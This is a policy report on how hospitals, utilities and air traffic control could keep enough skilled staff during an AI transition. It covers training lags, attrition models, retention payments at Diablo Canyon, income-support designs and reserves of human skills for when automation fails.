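Returning nurses need little training, but most displaced workers would need full training. The table gives typical training times for American recruits, which vary by state and employer.

| Job | Usual time to qualify | Other barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home aide | A few weeks | Lifting patients, night shifts |
| Airport screener | Four to six months | Security checks |
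| Water treatment operator | Often about a year for a basic licence, longer for large plants | State exams, supervised experience |
| Technician for air traffic control equipment | Two years on average | Certification on each system |
| Registered nurse | Two to four years, or 12 to 18 months for some graduates | Clinical placements, national exam |
| Line worker | Three to four years | Heights, heavy work, travel after storms |
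| Air traffic controller | More than five years on average from provisional job offer | Age limit, medical and security checks |

The figure for technicians comes from the FAA's *The Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026*, and the figure for controllers comes from the National Academies' *Plan Execution* (2025). Waiting for medical and security clearance alone can take two of the five years.

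A large number of applicants may yield few controllers. In the 2024 fiscal year, 12,859 people without experience in the job applied to the FAA. A third of them failed to meet basic requirements, such as being no older than 31. Many of the rest never took the aptitude test, and only 41% of those who did scored high enough for a provisional offer. About half of such candidates usually pass the medical and security checks, and about 70% of new hires eventually qualify. At those rates, 100 applicants would produce about six controllers, and a 40-year-old accountant could not be one of them. (The FAA was considering a higher age limit in 2025.)

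Location and pay would rule out more people. Suppose a 48-year-old accountant loses a $90,000 job and could start a four-year line-worker apprenticeship that pays $45,000 but requires moving to another town. The work is heavy and outdoors, and the accountant might have only 15 years left to work after finishing the apprenticeship. Korinek and colleagues found that unemployed professionals have rarely moved outside cognitive occupations, so many people in this position would first spend months looking for another office job.

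Jobs with short training are more promising. A displaced office worker could become a nursing-home aide within weeks, or take over a hospital's ordering, records and appointments so that nurses can spend more time with patients.

### Where training places run short

Nursing schools already receive more qualified applications than they can accept. Applications to American entry-level nursing degrees rose by 17.1% in 2025, but enrolment rose by only 7.6%, according to AACN's *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026). Those programmes turned away 75,255 qualified applications. The number of people turned away was smaller, because many applied to several schools and some found a place elsewhere.

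Nursing schools lacked classrooms, teachers, and hospital placements with experienced nurses to supervise students. More applicants would not fix these shortages. Graduate nursing programmes, which train most future teachers, also turned away nearly 17,000 applications, so the current shortage of teachers could worsen future ones.

Air traffic control is also short of instructors. The FAA's academy relies almost entirely on former controllers past the working age limit of 56, and too few of them want to teach. The agency's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* calls training capacity the main constraint on growth. If rising share prices or a state income let more retirees live without paid work, essential employers could lose instructors as well as operators.

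Hiring figures can make a recovery look much faster than it is. In 2024 the FAA hired 1,811 controllers and lost 1,400, including trainees who failed, so its workforce grew by 411. Only 108 of those were fully certified controllers or certified controllers retraining at a new site. The agency planned in 2025 to hire about 8,900 people by the end of 2028 and expected to lose more than 6,800, according to Flying's *FAA ATC Workforce Plan Highlights Challenges in Ending Shortage*. About half of the net gain would be trainees.

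### A service of 1,000 people

A simple calculation gives a sense of how long a shortage could last. Suppose a service employs 1,000 qualified people, loses 6% of them a year and trains 60 replacements. Its size stays constant. Then attrition jumps to 15%, and the number of staff changes as follows:

yearly change in staff = newly qualified people − (attrition × current staff)

At first the service loses 150 people a year and gains 60. Losses slow as the workforce shrinks, because 15% of a smaller number is less. If the employer doubles its intake on the first day and training takes 18 months, the results are:

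| Time since attrition rose | Staff if intake stays at 60 | Staff if intake doubles at once |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 880 | 880 |
| 3 years | 780 | 860 |
| 5 years | 680 | 850 |
| Eventually | 400 | 800 |

Doubling the intake makes no difference for 18 months and never restores the original workforce. To maintain a workforce of 1,000 with 15% annual attrition, the service would need 150 newly qualified staff every year. If only 70% of trainees finished, it would have to recruit about 214 trainees a year.

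Training also takes time from staff who are already scarce. After 18 months, the doubled intake means 90 extra trainees. If each takes up a fifth of a qualified colleague's time, the service loses the work of 18 of its 880 staff. With the five-year lag typical of controllers, staff would fall to 680 before the first extra recruit qualified.

Former staff with valid licences help much more in the short run. If 60 of them returned on the first day and then left at the same rate as everyone else, the service would have about 930 people after 18 months instead of 880.

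The example assumes that attrition jumps at once and stays high, which may be too pessimistic. A deep slump could lower attrition, because people hold on to a secure job when there are few others. Displaced workers might help the services in this example more by making current staff reluctant to leave than by applying to work there.

### Which work machines would take over

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that machines will eventually do most essential work. The paper is about an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and policing. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep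 growing while the amount of it stays fixed, as may be true of hospitality and the arts.

For each kind of work, people and machines add up:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of human labour)

Restrepo counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of compute. If only people did some bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else, and growth would stall. It therefore eventually becomes worthwhile to use machines for every bottleneck, although people may keep working alongside them. Those people's wages cannot rise above the cost of the compute that could replace them. If the compute to replace an hour of a line worker's labour costs $60, employers will not pay a line worker $70 an hour.

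A service can matter for survival without being a bottleneck for growth. A hospice could stay the same size for decades without holding back the economy, but its patients would still need a nurse every night. Restrepo's theory is therefore more useful for predicting the future of power stations than that of some hospital wards.

The theory also allows for a difficult transition, depending on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. If compute is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, each advance puts some people out of work at once, while those whose work AI still can't do earn large premiums for a time. Their pay drops suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks. Grid operators' pay could peak a year before utilities stop needing them, and students who foresaw this would not train for the job.

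Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", whereas in the AGI economy nobody would miss our work. Essential services need enough staff throughout the transition from one economy to the other, and the theory does not predict how long that transition will take.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that automation could take a long time, because it can be possible and still cost more than a worker. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if automation costs halved every year. Ten years of halving cuts a cost about a thousandfold, so this can only be true of tasks where automation is extremely expensive relative to the labour it saves. A small waterworks with unusual old equipment might have several such tasks.

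Some of their other evidence is out of date. They cited AI's score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, but that was in August 2025 and AI has advanced enormously since. Their argument about cost does not depend on that score, but it also gets weaker as AI gets cheaper.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt Restrepo's conclusion that workers as a group will earn more than before. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If AI diagnosed faults on the grid and left operators only routine checks, a utility might pay them less and find it harder to keep them, even though it still needed them on shift.

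### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots have become much more capable. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. General-purpose language models can now also control robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

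How useful robots are to a hospital or a utility depends on how much harm their mistakes can do. A factory worker can pick up a part that a robot drops, but an error near a live wire can kill someone. If repairing a power line took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96% of the time, it would complete only 44% of repairs without an error.

Most robots in essential services still do only part of a job. Drones and walking robots inspect power lines and substations, but people do most of the repairs. In some hospitals, delivery robots carry medicines and samples, which saves nurses some walking. Most surgical robots need a surgeon at the controls.

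Automation has gone further in transport. During the French pension strikes of December 2019, the two driverless lines of the Paris metro kept running while most others closed or ran only at rush hour. But these lines still need control-room staff and technicians, and converting the older one to driverless trains took several years.

Software could help sooner by making better use of existing staff. American air traffic controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing aircraft, and the FAA thinks scheduling tools could raise this to more than five. That would be like having a quarter more controllers, which would more than replace the 140 people lost in the three-year example above. The gain is only a forecast, because the agency still makes its schedules by hand.

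The FAA has nevertheless cut its staffing target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026). About 11,000 are in post, so the lower target reduced the official shortage from roughly 3,600 to 1,600 without anyone new qualifying. *Flying* reports that the controllers' union disputes the new staffing model. Some of the controllers' spare time may be a useful reserve for sudden peaks in traffic, and a controller can work in only one tower at a time, however shifts are scheduled.

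### Who takes over when the machine fails

A machine can do nearly all of a job and still leave the minimum crew unchanged. Suppose an AI system runs a utility's control room and needs human help for only 20 hours a year. If nobody can predict those hours and help must come within minutes, the utility has to keep a qualified person available for all 8,760 hours of the year. That takes about five people per post, the same as before.

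One team could cover several sites instead. If each of ten plants needed help on 1% of days, and their faults were unrelated, two or more would need it at once on only 0.4% of days. But if all ten used the same software, one fault could disable them together, much as one virus can keep many workers home. A team large enough for one plant would then have to help all ten.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts that machines can't do, which are often the hardest. The operator then has to handle rare emergencies after months of watching a machine do everything else.

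Pilots offer some evidence of what happens to skills that people rarely use. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble deciding what to do next, recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the usual map display. The equivalent for a grid operator would be remembering how to open a breaker but being unsure which one to open.

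Doctors who work with AI may lose skills within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When doctors examined patients without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop.

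Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that the greater loss may come in the next generation. An employer sees AI producing good work, decides it needs fewer people, and stops hiring beginners. Everything seems fine until an unusual failure, when few people are left who understand the system. The paper does not measure how often this happens, and its evidence comes mostly from software companies, so applying its argument to power or water is an analogy.

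Automation could plausibly leave new staff with too little practice, because trainees in these services learn on routine work. A new grid operator handles hundreds of ordinary switching jobs before facing a blackout. If a machine does those jobs, the trainee needs a simulator or some shifts with the automation turned off. A utility with highly automated control rooms would need something like the rule that requires reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts, and would have to pay people to practise work that its machines normally do better.

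## Pay and income support that keep people in essential jobs

A hospital or utility that cannot quickly replace its skilled staff or automate their work has to persuade them to stay. Whether higher pay will keep them depends on why they want to leave. A pay rise can match a data centre's offer, but it does little to reassure an operator who expects the control room to close in three years.

### Higher base pay

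Base pay matters most when other employers offer more. Carol Propper and John Van Reenen (2010) studied English hospitals, where a national scale kept nurses' pay similar everywhere while other local wages varied widely. Where those other wages were 10% higher, the death rate among patients admitted with heart attacks was 7% higher. Hospitals in those areas had trouble keeping permanent nurses and relied more on temporary ones.

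Estimates of how many extra staff a pay rise brings in vary widely. Douglas Staiger and colleagues (2010) studied a change in how American veterans' hospitals set nurses' pay and found that a 10% rise increased the number of nurses by only about 1% in the short run. Torberg Falch (2010) studied Norwegian schools that paid teachers a premium of about 10% because of long-standing vacancies. His estimate implies that the premium increased the number of teachers by about 14%.

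Suppose a hospital employs 1,000 nurses at $90,000 each. A 10% raise would cost $9 million a year for the existing nurses alone. The hospital would gain ten nurses under the American estimate and 140 under the Norwegian one. Including the raises for existing nurses, each added nurse would cost about $1 million a year in the first case and about $163,000 in the second. But the Norwegian schools could draw teachers from other schools, and each hospital would gain fewer nurses if every hospital raised pay at once.

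A pay rise is also hard to reverse. That may not matter for nurses, whom hospitals will probably need for decades, but a raise is an expensive way to keep a control room staffed for three more years. Someone who no longer needs the wage may respond to a raise by working fewer shifts.

### Hazard pay

Employers and governments offer hazard pay for work that is temporarily dangerous. Because staff earn it by the hour, it encourages them to turn up this week but gives them little reason to stay for the next three years.

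Pennsylvania and Minnesota used extra pay for essential workers very differently during COVID-19. In 2020 Pennsylvania offered employers $50 million in grants to pay low-wage essential workers an extra $3 an hour for ten weeks. That came to as much as $1,200 per full-time worker, enough for only about 42,000 people. Minnesota set aside $500 million for people who had worked on the front line between March 2020 and June 2021. More than a million qualified, so each received $487. The payments may have been a fair reward, but they arrived in autumn 2022, too late to persuade anyone to come to work in 2020.

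Neither state set up a comparison group, so it is unclear whether Pennsylvania's payments reduced absence. An AI transition would not bring new physical danger to most of these jobs, so the closest equivalent to these payments would be extra pay for night shifts and other hours that become harder to fill as colleagues leave.

### Payments for staying

A retention payment gives staff an incentive to stay until a set date, whatever their reason for wanting to leave. The best evidence comes from a 2019 randomised trial in Virginia, in which Daphna Bassok and colleagues offered some early-childhood teachers up to $1,500, in instalments, for staying at the same site over eight months. At childcare centres, 30% of teachers without the offer left, compared with 15% of those with it. These teachers earned little, so the same sum would probably do much less to keep a better-paid grid operator.

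Results for school teachers are weaker but still positive. North Carolina paid an extra $1,800 a year to maths, science and special-education teachers in struggling schools from 2001 to 2004. Charles Clotfelter and colleagues (2008) estimated that the bonus reduced their turnover by 17%, even though many teachers misunderstood who was eligible.

The effect of retention payments may fade once they end. In an American trial that Steven Glazerman and colleagues reported in 2013, districts paid successful teachers $20,000 over two years to move to low-scoring schools and stay there. During those two years, 93% stayed, compared with 70% of teachers in similar posts without the payment. By the following autumn, 60% of the paid teachers and 51% of the others were still there, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping staff for two years could still be enough for a service that needs that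 long to train replacements.

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has used retention payments for a decade to keep staff who expected to lose their jobs at its Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California. In 2016 the company proposed closing the station's two reactors in 2024 and 2025, but it needed nearly the whole crew until then. Its lawyer told the state regulator that many of the most experienced staff could retire immediately without losing money. He said PG&E could "manage 14 percent attrition of our skilled workers" but that more would be a serious challenge, according to New Times.

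PG&E wanted to pay everyone at the plant an extra 25% of base salary for each year they stayed, at a cost of about $352 million over seven years. According to the California Energy Commission's 2023 assessment of the plant, the state's ratepayer advocates did not want customers to pay for the first four years, and a pro-nuclear group called the programme unnecessary, except perhaps for a few hard-to-fill posts.

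In January 2018, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) cut the payment to 15% of salary. It also approved $11.3 million to retrain workers, according to the CPUC's announcement. Based on its contact with staff, the plant's independent safety committee thought 15% was too little. The state legislature restored the full 25% later that year.

More than 90% of eligible staff completed the first four-year retention agreement, and nearly 97% joined the second, according to PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023). The safety committee reported in 2022 that most operators and instrument technicians had stayed. These are good results, but PG&E published its figures while asking for more money, and there was no similar plant without retention payments to compare with Diablo Canyon. Some staff would surely have stayed anyway. Members of the plant's main electrical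 workers' union earned an average base salary of about $131,000 in 2023, which would have been hard to match nearby.

A state law of September 2022 postponed the closure, allowing the reactors to run until 2029 and 2030, and PG&E redesigned the programme because its workforce was ageing. Of 1,217 employees, 282 (23%) could retire in 2023, and the company expected the share who could retire to reach 34% by 2028. It kept the payment at 25% but split the seven years into four periods, two of them lasting 16 months or less, so that employees close to retirement could commit to a short one.

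The longest period runs from January 2026 to December 2028. Staff receive a payment after each year but must repay all the money from that period if they leave before it ends. Based on PG&E's salary forecasts, an average member of the electrical workers' union who left in December 2028 would have to repay about $75,000 and would miss another $39,000. A month later, the same person could leave and keep all the money. The incentive to stay is strongest just before the deadline and then disappears, so several experienced operators could leave in the same month. Giving different crews different end dates would reduce that risk.

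The payments also cover only part of the workforce that keeps the reactors running. IBEW 1245, the electrical workers' union, agreed to limit the payments to regular full-time staff whose jobs would disappear. PG&E's later programme excludes people on temporary assignment and the contractors needed for refuelling.

In April 2026 the NRC renewed the reactors' licences until 2044 and 2045. California still has to decide whether the plant may run beyond 2030 (Parsons, 2026, *The Economics of Continued Operation of the Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant*). The CPUC (2025) puts the cost of retention from September 2023 to November 2030 at $390 million. Including the earlier programme, customers will have paid nearly $740 million over 14 years to keep people in jobs that may last until 2045. Without the payments, though, PG&E might have had too few operators to run the plant when the state decided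 to keep it open.

Utilities that expect to automate a control room are similarly unsure when it will happen. They would do better to promise payments for short, renewable periods than to make one large promise tied to a forecast.

### Paying everyone to keep a few

Most people who receive a retention payment would have stayed without it. The cost of each departure prevented is therefore much higher than the payment itself:

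cost per departure prevented = payment per person ÷ fall in attrition

Suppose a service pays $10,000 to each of its 1,000 staff, and yearly attrition falls from 15% to 10%. It spends $10 million to keep 50 more people, or $200,000 for each. If it pays only the 900 who stay, the cost is $180,000 for each. At the Virginia childcare centres, where a $1,500 payment cut departures by 15 percentage points, the same calculation gives $10,000 for each additional person kept.

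Paying only some workers saves money when that group responds more strongly to the payment, or when losing one of its members does more damage. If the service pays only its 200 licensed operators and their attrition also falls by five percentage points, it spends $2 million to keep ten people, which is still $200,000 each. If their attrition fell from 25% to 10%, it would keep 30 people at about $67,000 each.

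Paying even $200,000 to keep an operator may be worthwhile if their departure would take a control room below its minimum crew. PG&E's first programme cost customers about $50 million a year. Diablo Canyon earned that much from market sales of electricity in about 12 days in 2022, when power prices were high, and would have needed 39 days at 2020 prices. If the payments prevented one staffing failure that would have shut both reactors for six weeks, they would have paid for themselves that year, even at 2020 prices. The same payments would probably be a waste for a clerical office that can work through a backlog later.

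### Resentment

Targeted payments can drive away the people who don't get them. Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani (2018) tested this with Indian workers who spent a month making simple goods in small teams. In some teams everyone earned the same, and in others pay differed. Unequal pay reduced attendance by 18 percentage points when workers could not easily see who was more productive, but the researchers found no such effect when the better-paid workers were visibly more productive.

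American hospitals and waterworks are very different workplaces, but the result suggests that staff will accept a pay difference more easily if they can see the reason for it. A premium for holding an operator's licence or working nights is easy to explain, and others can often qualify for it. A secret bonus for people who managers think might resign is much harder to defend, and it rewards anyone who threatens to leave.

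Diablo Canyon combined the two approaches. Every eligible employee received 25% of base pay, which included the extra pay that licensed operators and some firefighters already earned, so their payments were larger. This avoided an open dispute over whose job was essential, but PG&E also paid managers and office staff it could have replaced more easily.

### Severance, pensions and shifts

Guaranteed severance most directly addresses the fear that a job will disappear. Suppose an operator earns $100,000, expects the control room to close in two years, and could move now to a secure job paying $90,000. Staying brings in an extra $20,000 over the two years. But if there is an even chance of a year without work afterwards, the expected loss is $45,000, half a year's pay at the other job. A guarantee of at least $25,000 on closure would cover the difference.

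One large advantage of severance over retention payments is that the employer pays nothing if the job survives. But severance only works if workers believe they will receive it, so a utility close to bankruptcy would need to put the money in a separate fund or obtain a government guarantee. At Diablo Canyon, a member of the commission cited the severance package as one reason for approving the closure plan, according to Power Magazine.

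Voluntary severance, which pays people to leave early, can backfire if the work lasts longer than forecast. PG&E offered it to some groups of experienced workers at Diablo Canyon, and about 22 people were due to leave at the end of June 2022. The law extending the plant's life came about two months later.

Pensions matter more for older staff. When Germany decided to phase out coal power, it promised up to five years of bridging income to workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs as a result. Someone who resigns early for another job gives up that protection. But a pension no longer gives people a reason to stay once they can draw it in full, which was PG&E's problem. An employer can then offer a larger pension for each further year of work, or let people draw part of it while they work half-time and train their successors.

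Workers could value better shifts more as they grow richer. In a hiring experiment at an American call centre, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017) found that the average applicant would give up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule set by the employer at a week's notice. A hospital can publish rosters months ahead and let nurses swap shifts at little cost, but neither measure helps an operator whose job is about to end.

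Shorter hours, by contrast, would require more people for every round-the-clock post, so the employer would have to recruit before cutting hours.

### Income support when there are fewer jobs

Governments may need to support many people who cannot find work, and the design of that support affects whether essential staff stay. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays the most to people with no earnings and less to people who earn more. A wage subsidy adds to low pay. A job guarantee offers public work at a fixed wage to anyone who wants it.

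In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income for anyone contributing to society, broadly defined. Paid work, looking for work, training, caring for relatives and approved volunteering would all count. People who were ill, disabled or over pension age would qualify too.

The table compares how much income two workers would lose by leaving their jobs. It assumes a full benefit of $12,000 a year. The negative income tax payment falls by 30 cents for each dollar earned, the wage subsidy adds 20% to pay below $40,000, and guaranteed jobs pay $15 an hour. The comparison excludes other taxes and benefits.

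| Design, and what the worker does after leaving | Care assistant on $30,000 | Grid operator on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income, stops working | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Negative income tax, stops working | $21,000 | $88,000 |
| Wage subsidy, stops working | $36,000 | $100,000 |
| Participation income, cares for a relative | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Participation income, does nothing that qualifies | $42,000 | $112,000 |
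| Job guarantee, takes a guaranteed job | Gains $1,200 | $68,800 |

A basic income doesn't change how much people gain by working unless a tax on wages funds it. With a 30% tax, the care assistant would lose only $21,000 by leaving, the same as under the negative income tax, and the operator would lose only $70,000.

The negative income tax costs less because it pays nothing to the operator at work. This also weakens the care assistant's incentive to stay. Philip Robins (1985) found that in four American experiments between 1968 and 1982, husbands worked about two weeks less a year and wives about three weeks less. A hospital could manage these reductions if they came as shorter hours it could plan for, but would find it harder if people dropped individual night shifts.

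Wage subsidies keep people in work, but not necessarily in essential jobs. The care assistant would receive the same 20% for working in a shop. A government could instead subsidise particular sectors, as *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) suggests for education and elderly care. The government would then have to decide which jobs qualify, and that category can grow quickly, judging by pandemic lists of essential workers.

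A participation income gives the operator the strongest reason not to stop working altogether. But it doesn't encourage the operator to stay in the control room, because a job at a data centre also qualifies. Officials would also have to check claimants' activities. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton (2007) argue that officials would have to either monitor claimants intrusively or accept almost any activity, and that the second option would turn the scheme into a basic income with extra administration.

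The job guarantee could draw workers away from essential jobs or help fill them. A guaranteed job at $15 an hour would pay more than the care assistant earns, so care homes would have to raise wages or lose staff. But a government could also use the scheme to fill hospital jobs that need only short training, such as porter, cleaner or aide, though not licensed posts.

### Phasing in an unconditional income

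A government can limit the damage from a basic income by introducing it slowly. Suppose a service has 1,000 staff, and $12,000 a year for life would lead 7% of them to stop working, as the American lottery results suggest for well-paid operators. The service can train 20 extra people a year, and each takes 18 months to qualify.

If the full payment starts at once, the service could soon be 70 people short and would need five years to replace them all. If the payment rises in equal steps over six years, about 12 people leave each year. The shortage then peaks at about 18 people and ends within four years. If the employer starts the extra training 18 months before the first payment, the service can avoid a shortage.

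Some people will respond as soon as a larger state income is announced. An operator with savings, for example, might retire early because the money is on the way. A government could promise to delay the next increase whenever too many essential posts were empty, but then households could not rely on the money.

The larger problem is that displaced workers can't wait six years. One answer is to support them first through unemployment insurance, which generally excludes people who resign. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) proposes a national minimum benefit in the United States that would expand automatically when layoffs rise. This would support an accountant who has been laid off without paying a grid operator to quit. It would do less for graduates who haven't found work, unless the rules changed to include them.

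Giving people capital instead of cash would take effect gradually. Cheng and Schaal report that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson think broad ownership would take several decades to achieve, even under ambitious plans, and that governments should therefore start experimenting now. Dividends would grow slowly at first, leaving time to train replacements for workers who quit. But a sudden rise in AI share prices could make many owners rich enough to quit in the same year.

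### The case against tying income to work

Paying the new income only to people who work would exclude those who most need the money. If AI has removed half the jobs in accounting, requiring an accountant to work does not create a new job. The requirement could also push displaced people into accepting any job at any wage, which would lower pay for everyone doing similar work.

Experience with existing work requirements is discouraging. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some low-income adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours of work or similar activity each month. About 18,000 lost their coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) found no increase in employment, and more than 95% of those subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or did not understand it. A rule like this would not give hospitals more nurses, and some low-paid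 hospital staff could lose benefits through a reporting error.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that people are free only if they can refuse to work for others, which requires an income that does not depend on such work. On this view, if nobody will clean sewers at night once they have enough to live on, the old wage was too low, and employers should pay more, improve the work or automate it.

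The argument is persuasive about pay over the long run but weaker about the first two years, when a hospital may be unable to find enough nurses at any wage. Supporters of attaching conditions to the income also reply that all recipients still use water and hospitals, so it is fair to expect those who can contribute to do so. A participation income is meant to address that point without requiring a paid job.

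Combining an unconditional income with extra pay for essential staff seems better than using one payment for both purposes. The income would protect everyone from poverty, while the extra pay would go only to those who stay in hard-to-fill posts. The extra pay could rise or fall with the shortage without putting anyone's basic living standard at risk.

### What current AI transition plans propose

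Recent plans for an AI transition are mostly about people who lose their jobs, with little about employers who might lose their staff. Cheng and Schaal discuss wage insurance, job guarantees, sector subsidies, taxes on AI companies and public ownership, but not how to keep essential services staffed. Their subsidies for education and elder care are meant to preserve jobs for people, but a care home in a transition may be unable to fill the jobs it already has.

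Their long-term proposals suggest that governments may provide health care, childcare and education regardless of whether people work. This would raise demand for essential staff, including nurses to treat more patients. It would also make it easier for Americans who stay in a job for its health insurance to leave.

Horwitz and Moller, of the think tank Third Way, address staffing more directly. They want many more apprenticeships, including in health care, elder care and energy, and federal wage insurance for older workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. If the insurance covered half the lost pay, the 48-year-old accountant who gave up $90,000 for a $45,000 line-worker apprenticeship would receive another $22,500 a year. Cheng and Schaal cite an estimate that an earlier American wage insurance programme raised the chance of employment by 8% to 17%. Both measures bring in recruits but give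 existing staff no reason to stay.

In spring 2025 The Century Foundation proposed a fund to train workers displaced by AI. It would pay stipends on top of unemployment benefits, and bonuses for passing a final exam. The foundation designed the fund mainly to teach people to work with AI, but a displaced worker could also use the money to live on during a long course in nursing or water treatment.

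The AI company Anthropic published a list of possible economic policies in October 2025, including training grants, taxes on computing and national investment funds. The list also includes a tax incentive for employers to retain workers, but this is meant to discourage layoffs, and no policy on the list addresses how a hospital could keep nurses who want to leave.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies workers the country needs, such as electricians and cooling-system technicians. It proposes training more of them to build data centres and the power supply for AI. That could eventually ease the shortage at utilities and hospitals, but the plan has no measure to stop data centres from hiring away their electricians in the meantime.

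A newer proposal in Congress could fund support for workers, though it is not yet a staffing policy. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to create a federal trust fund, paid for by large AI companies, that would help workers and families through the disruption, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026). Price's proposal for a reserve of critical workers remains unusual because it starts with the workers a country cannot do without.

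## Reserves, mutual aid and legal duties to work

Some qualified staff will leave no matter how well an employer pays, and others may be ill or on strike when the service needs them. The employer needs outsiders who can still do the job. If too few agree to come, a government may be tempted to order them to work.

### A reserve of critical workers

Price wants state and federal governments to keep a reserve of human skills in critical sectors, even where AI has improved the work. Price argues that because nobody can predict the labour market well, leaders should choose policies that do less harm if the forecasts are wrong. The reserve would probably need programmes for training, preserving knowledge and retaining skills. For a power grid, that could mean keeping a small operator course open, recording how experienced staff restart a failed network, and paying former operators to practise.

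The paper *Position* makes a similar proposal for a "Strategic Human Capacity Reserve" as people lose skills they have delegated to AI. It leaves open which threats to prepare for, how to measure the skills and which policies to use.

Written instructions alone would probably not be enough. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026) describes interviews with emergency service staff about technology failures such as lost radio contact. Some managers wanted a book of procedures that crews could take off the wall. But the interviewees agreed that many frontline staff were not ready to switch quickly to manual methods.

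Price does not estimate the cost, but the rule for reactor operators allows a rough estimate. Seven eight-hour shifts a quarter come to 224 hours a year, or about $13,400 at $60 an hour. With a $5,000 retainer and $2,000 for tests and simulator time, each reservist would cost about $20,000 a year. About seven reservists would cost as much as one full-time operator at $150,000 with benefits. A national reserve of 10,000 would cost about $200 million a year.

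A utility could recover part of that money, because a reservist on shift frees a regular operator for leave or training. Five reservists would need only about 6% of the hours in a two-post control room. But once machines do the work, there are no ordinary shifts to share, so reservists have to do all their practice on simulators or with the automation switched off.

### Keeping unused skills current

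Recent practice can matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which the amount of recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. A retired operator with 30 years in control rooms may therefore be less ready than a younger one who practised last month.

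Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, and airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Encouraging practice without measuring it works less well. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to tell how often pilots did so.

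Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation whose staff use software to check work for errors. With the best software, staff catch 99.3% of errors, but the organisation stops giving them routine practice. When the software fails, they at first catch only 21.5%. With weaker software, they catch 86.8% while it works and 75% when it fails. The organisation stops the practice even though it bears the full cost of its errors, because the better the software is, the fewer extra errors human skill prevents while the software is working.

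A regulator could instead require a minimum level of skill. In the model, ensuring staff can always catch half the errors unaided raises costs by about 15% with the best software and not at all with weaker software.

The reserve must also last until new trainees are ready. Gan and Gan's formula for skill can be applied to numbers of people:

reserve needed at the start = people needed ÷ (share who stay available each month)^(months of training − 1)

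Suppose a country needs 100 reserve operators, training takes 24 months and 2% of the reserve drops out each month. It would have to start with about 159 people. If some trainees were already halfway through the course, it could start with fewer.

### Volunteers and retirees in 2020

Governments that built reserves during the pandemic used only a small part of them. About 73,000 former nurses in the United Kingdom could join a temporary register, and 14,251 did, according to NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020). Of the 11,834 with addresses in England, 3,490 became ready for work and 1,007 started a job through the national scheme. Others may have found work by contacting hospitals directly.

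The national checks were slow. After nurses completed the survey, employers waited an average of 26.5 days for their details, which often omitted their skills or available hours. Some nurses who reached a ward gave up because colleagues did not know they were returners and expected them to take a full caseload immediately.

People were much more useful when a hospital already knew them. NHS Professionals, a staffing agency, booked 134,458 shifts, about 19 each, for 7,153 nurses, midwives and care assistants whom a hospital had approved in advance. It booked only 18,196 shifts, at most six each, for the 4,224 nurses and midwives it had cleared who had no link to a hospital. The comparison is rough because about half of the first group were care assistants.

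Low demand may explain some of the waste. NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* reports that hospitals needed fewer returning health professionals than expected, and that 15,245 had passed the checks and 2,140 had started work. But hospital managers told the nursing review they would have employed more returners if they had known more about them. The scheme eventually brought back over 4,000 clinicians, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*.

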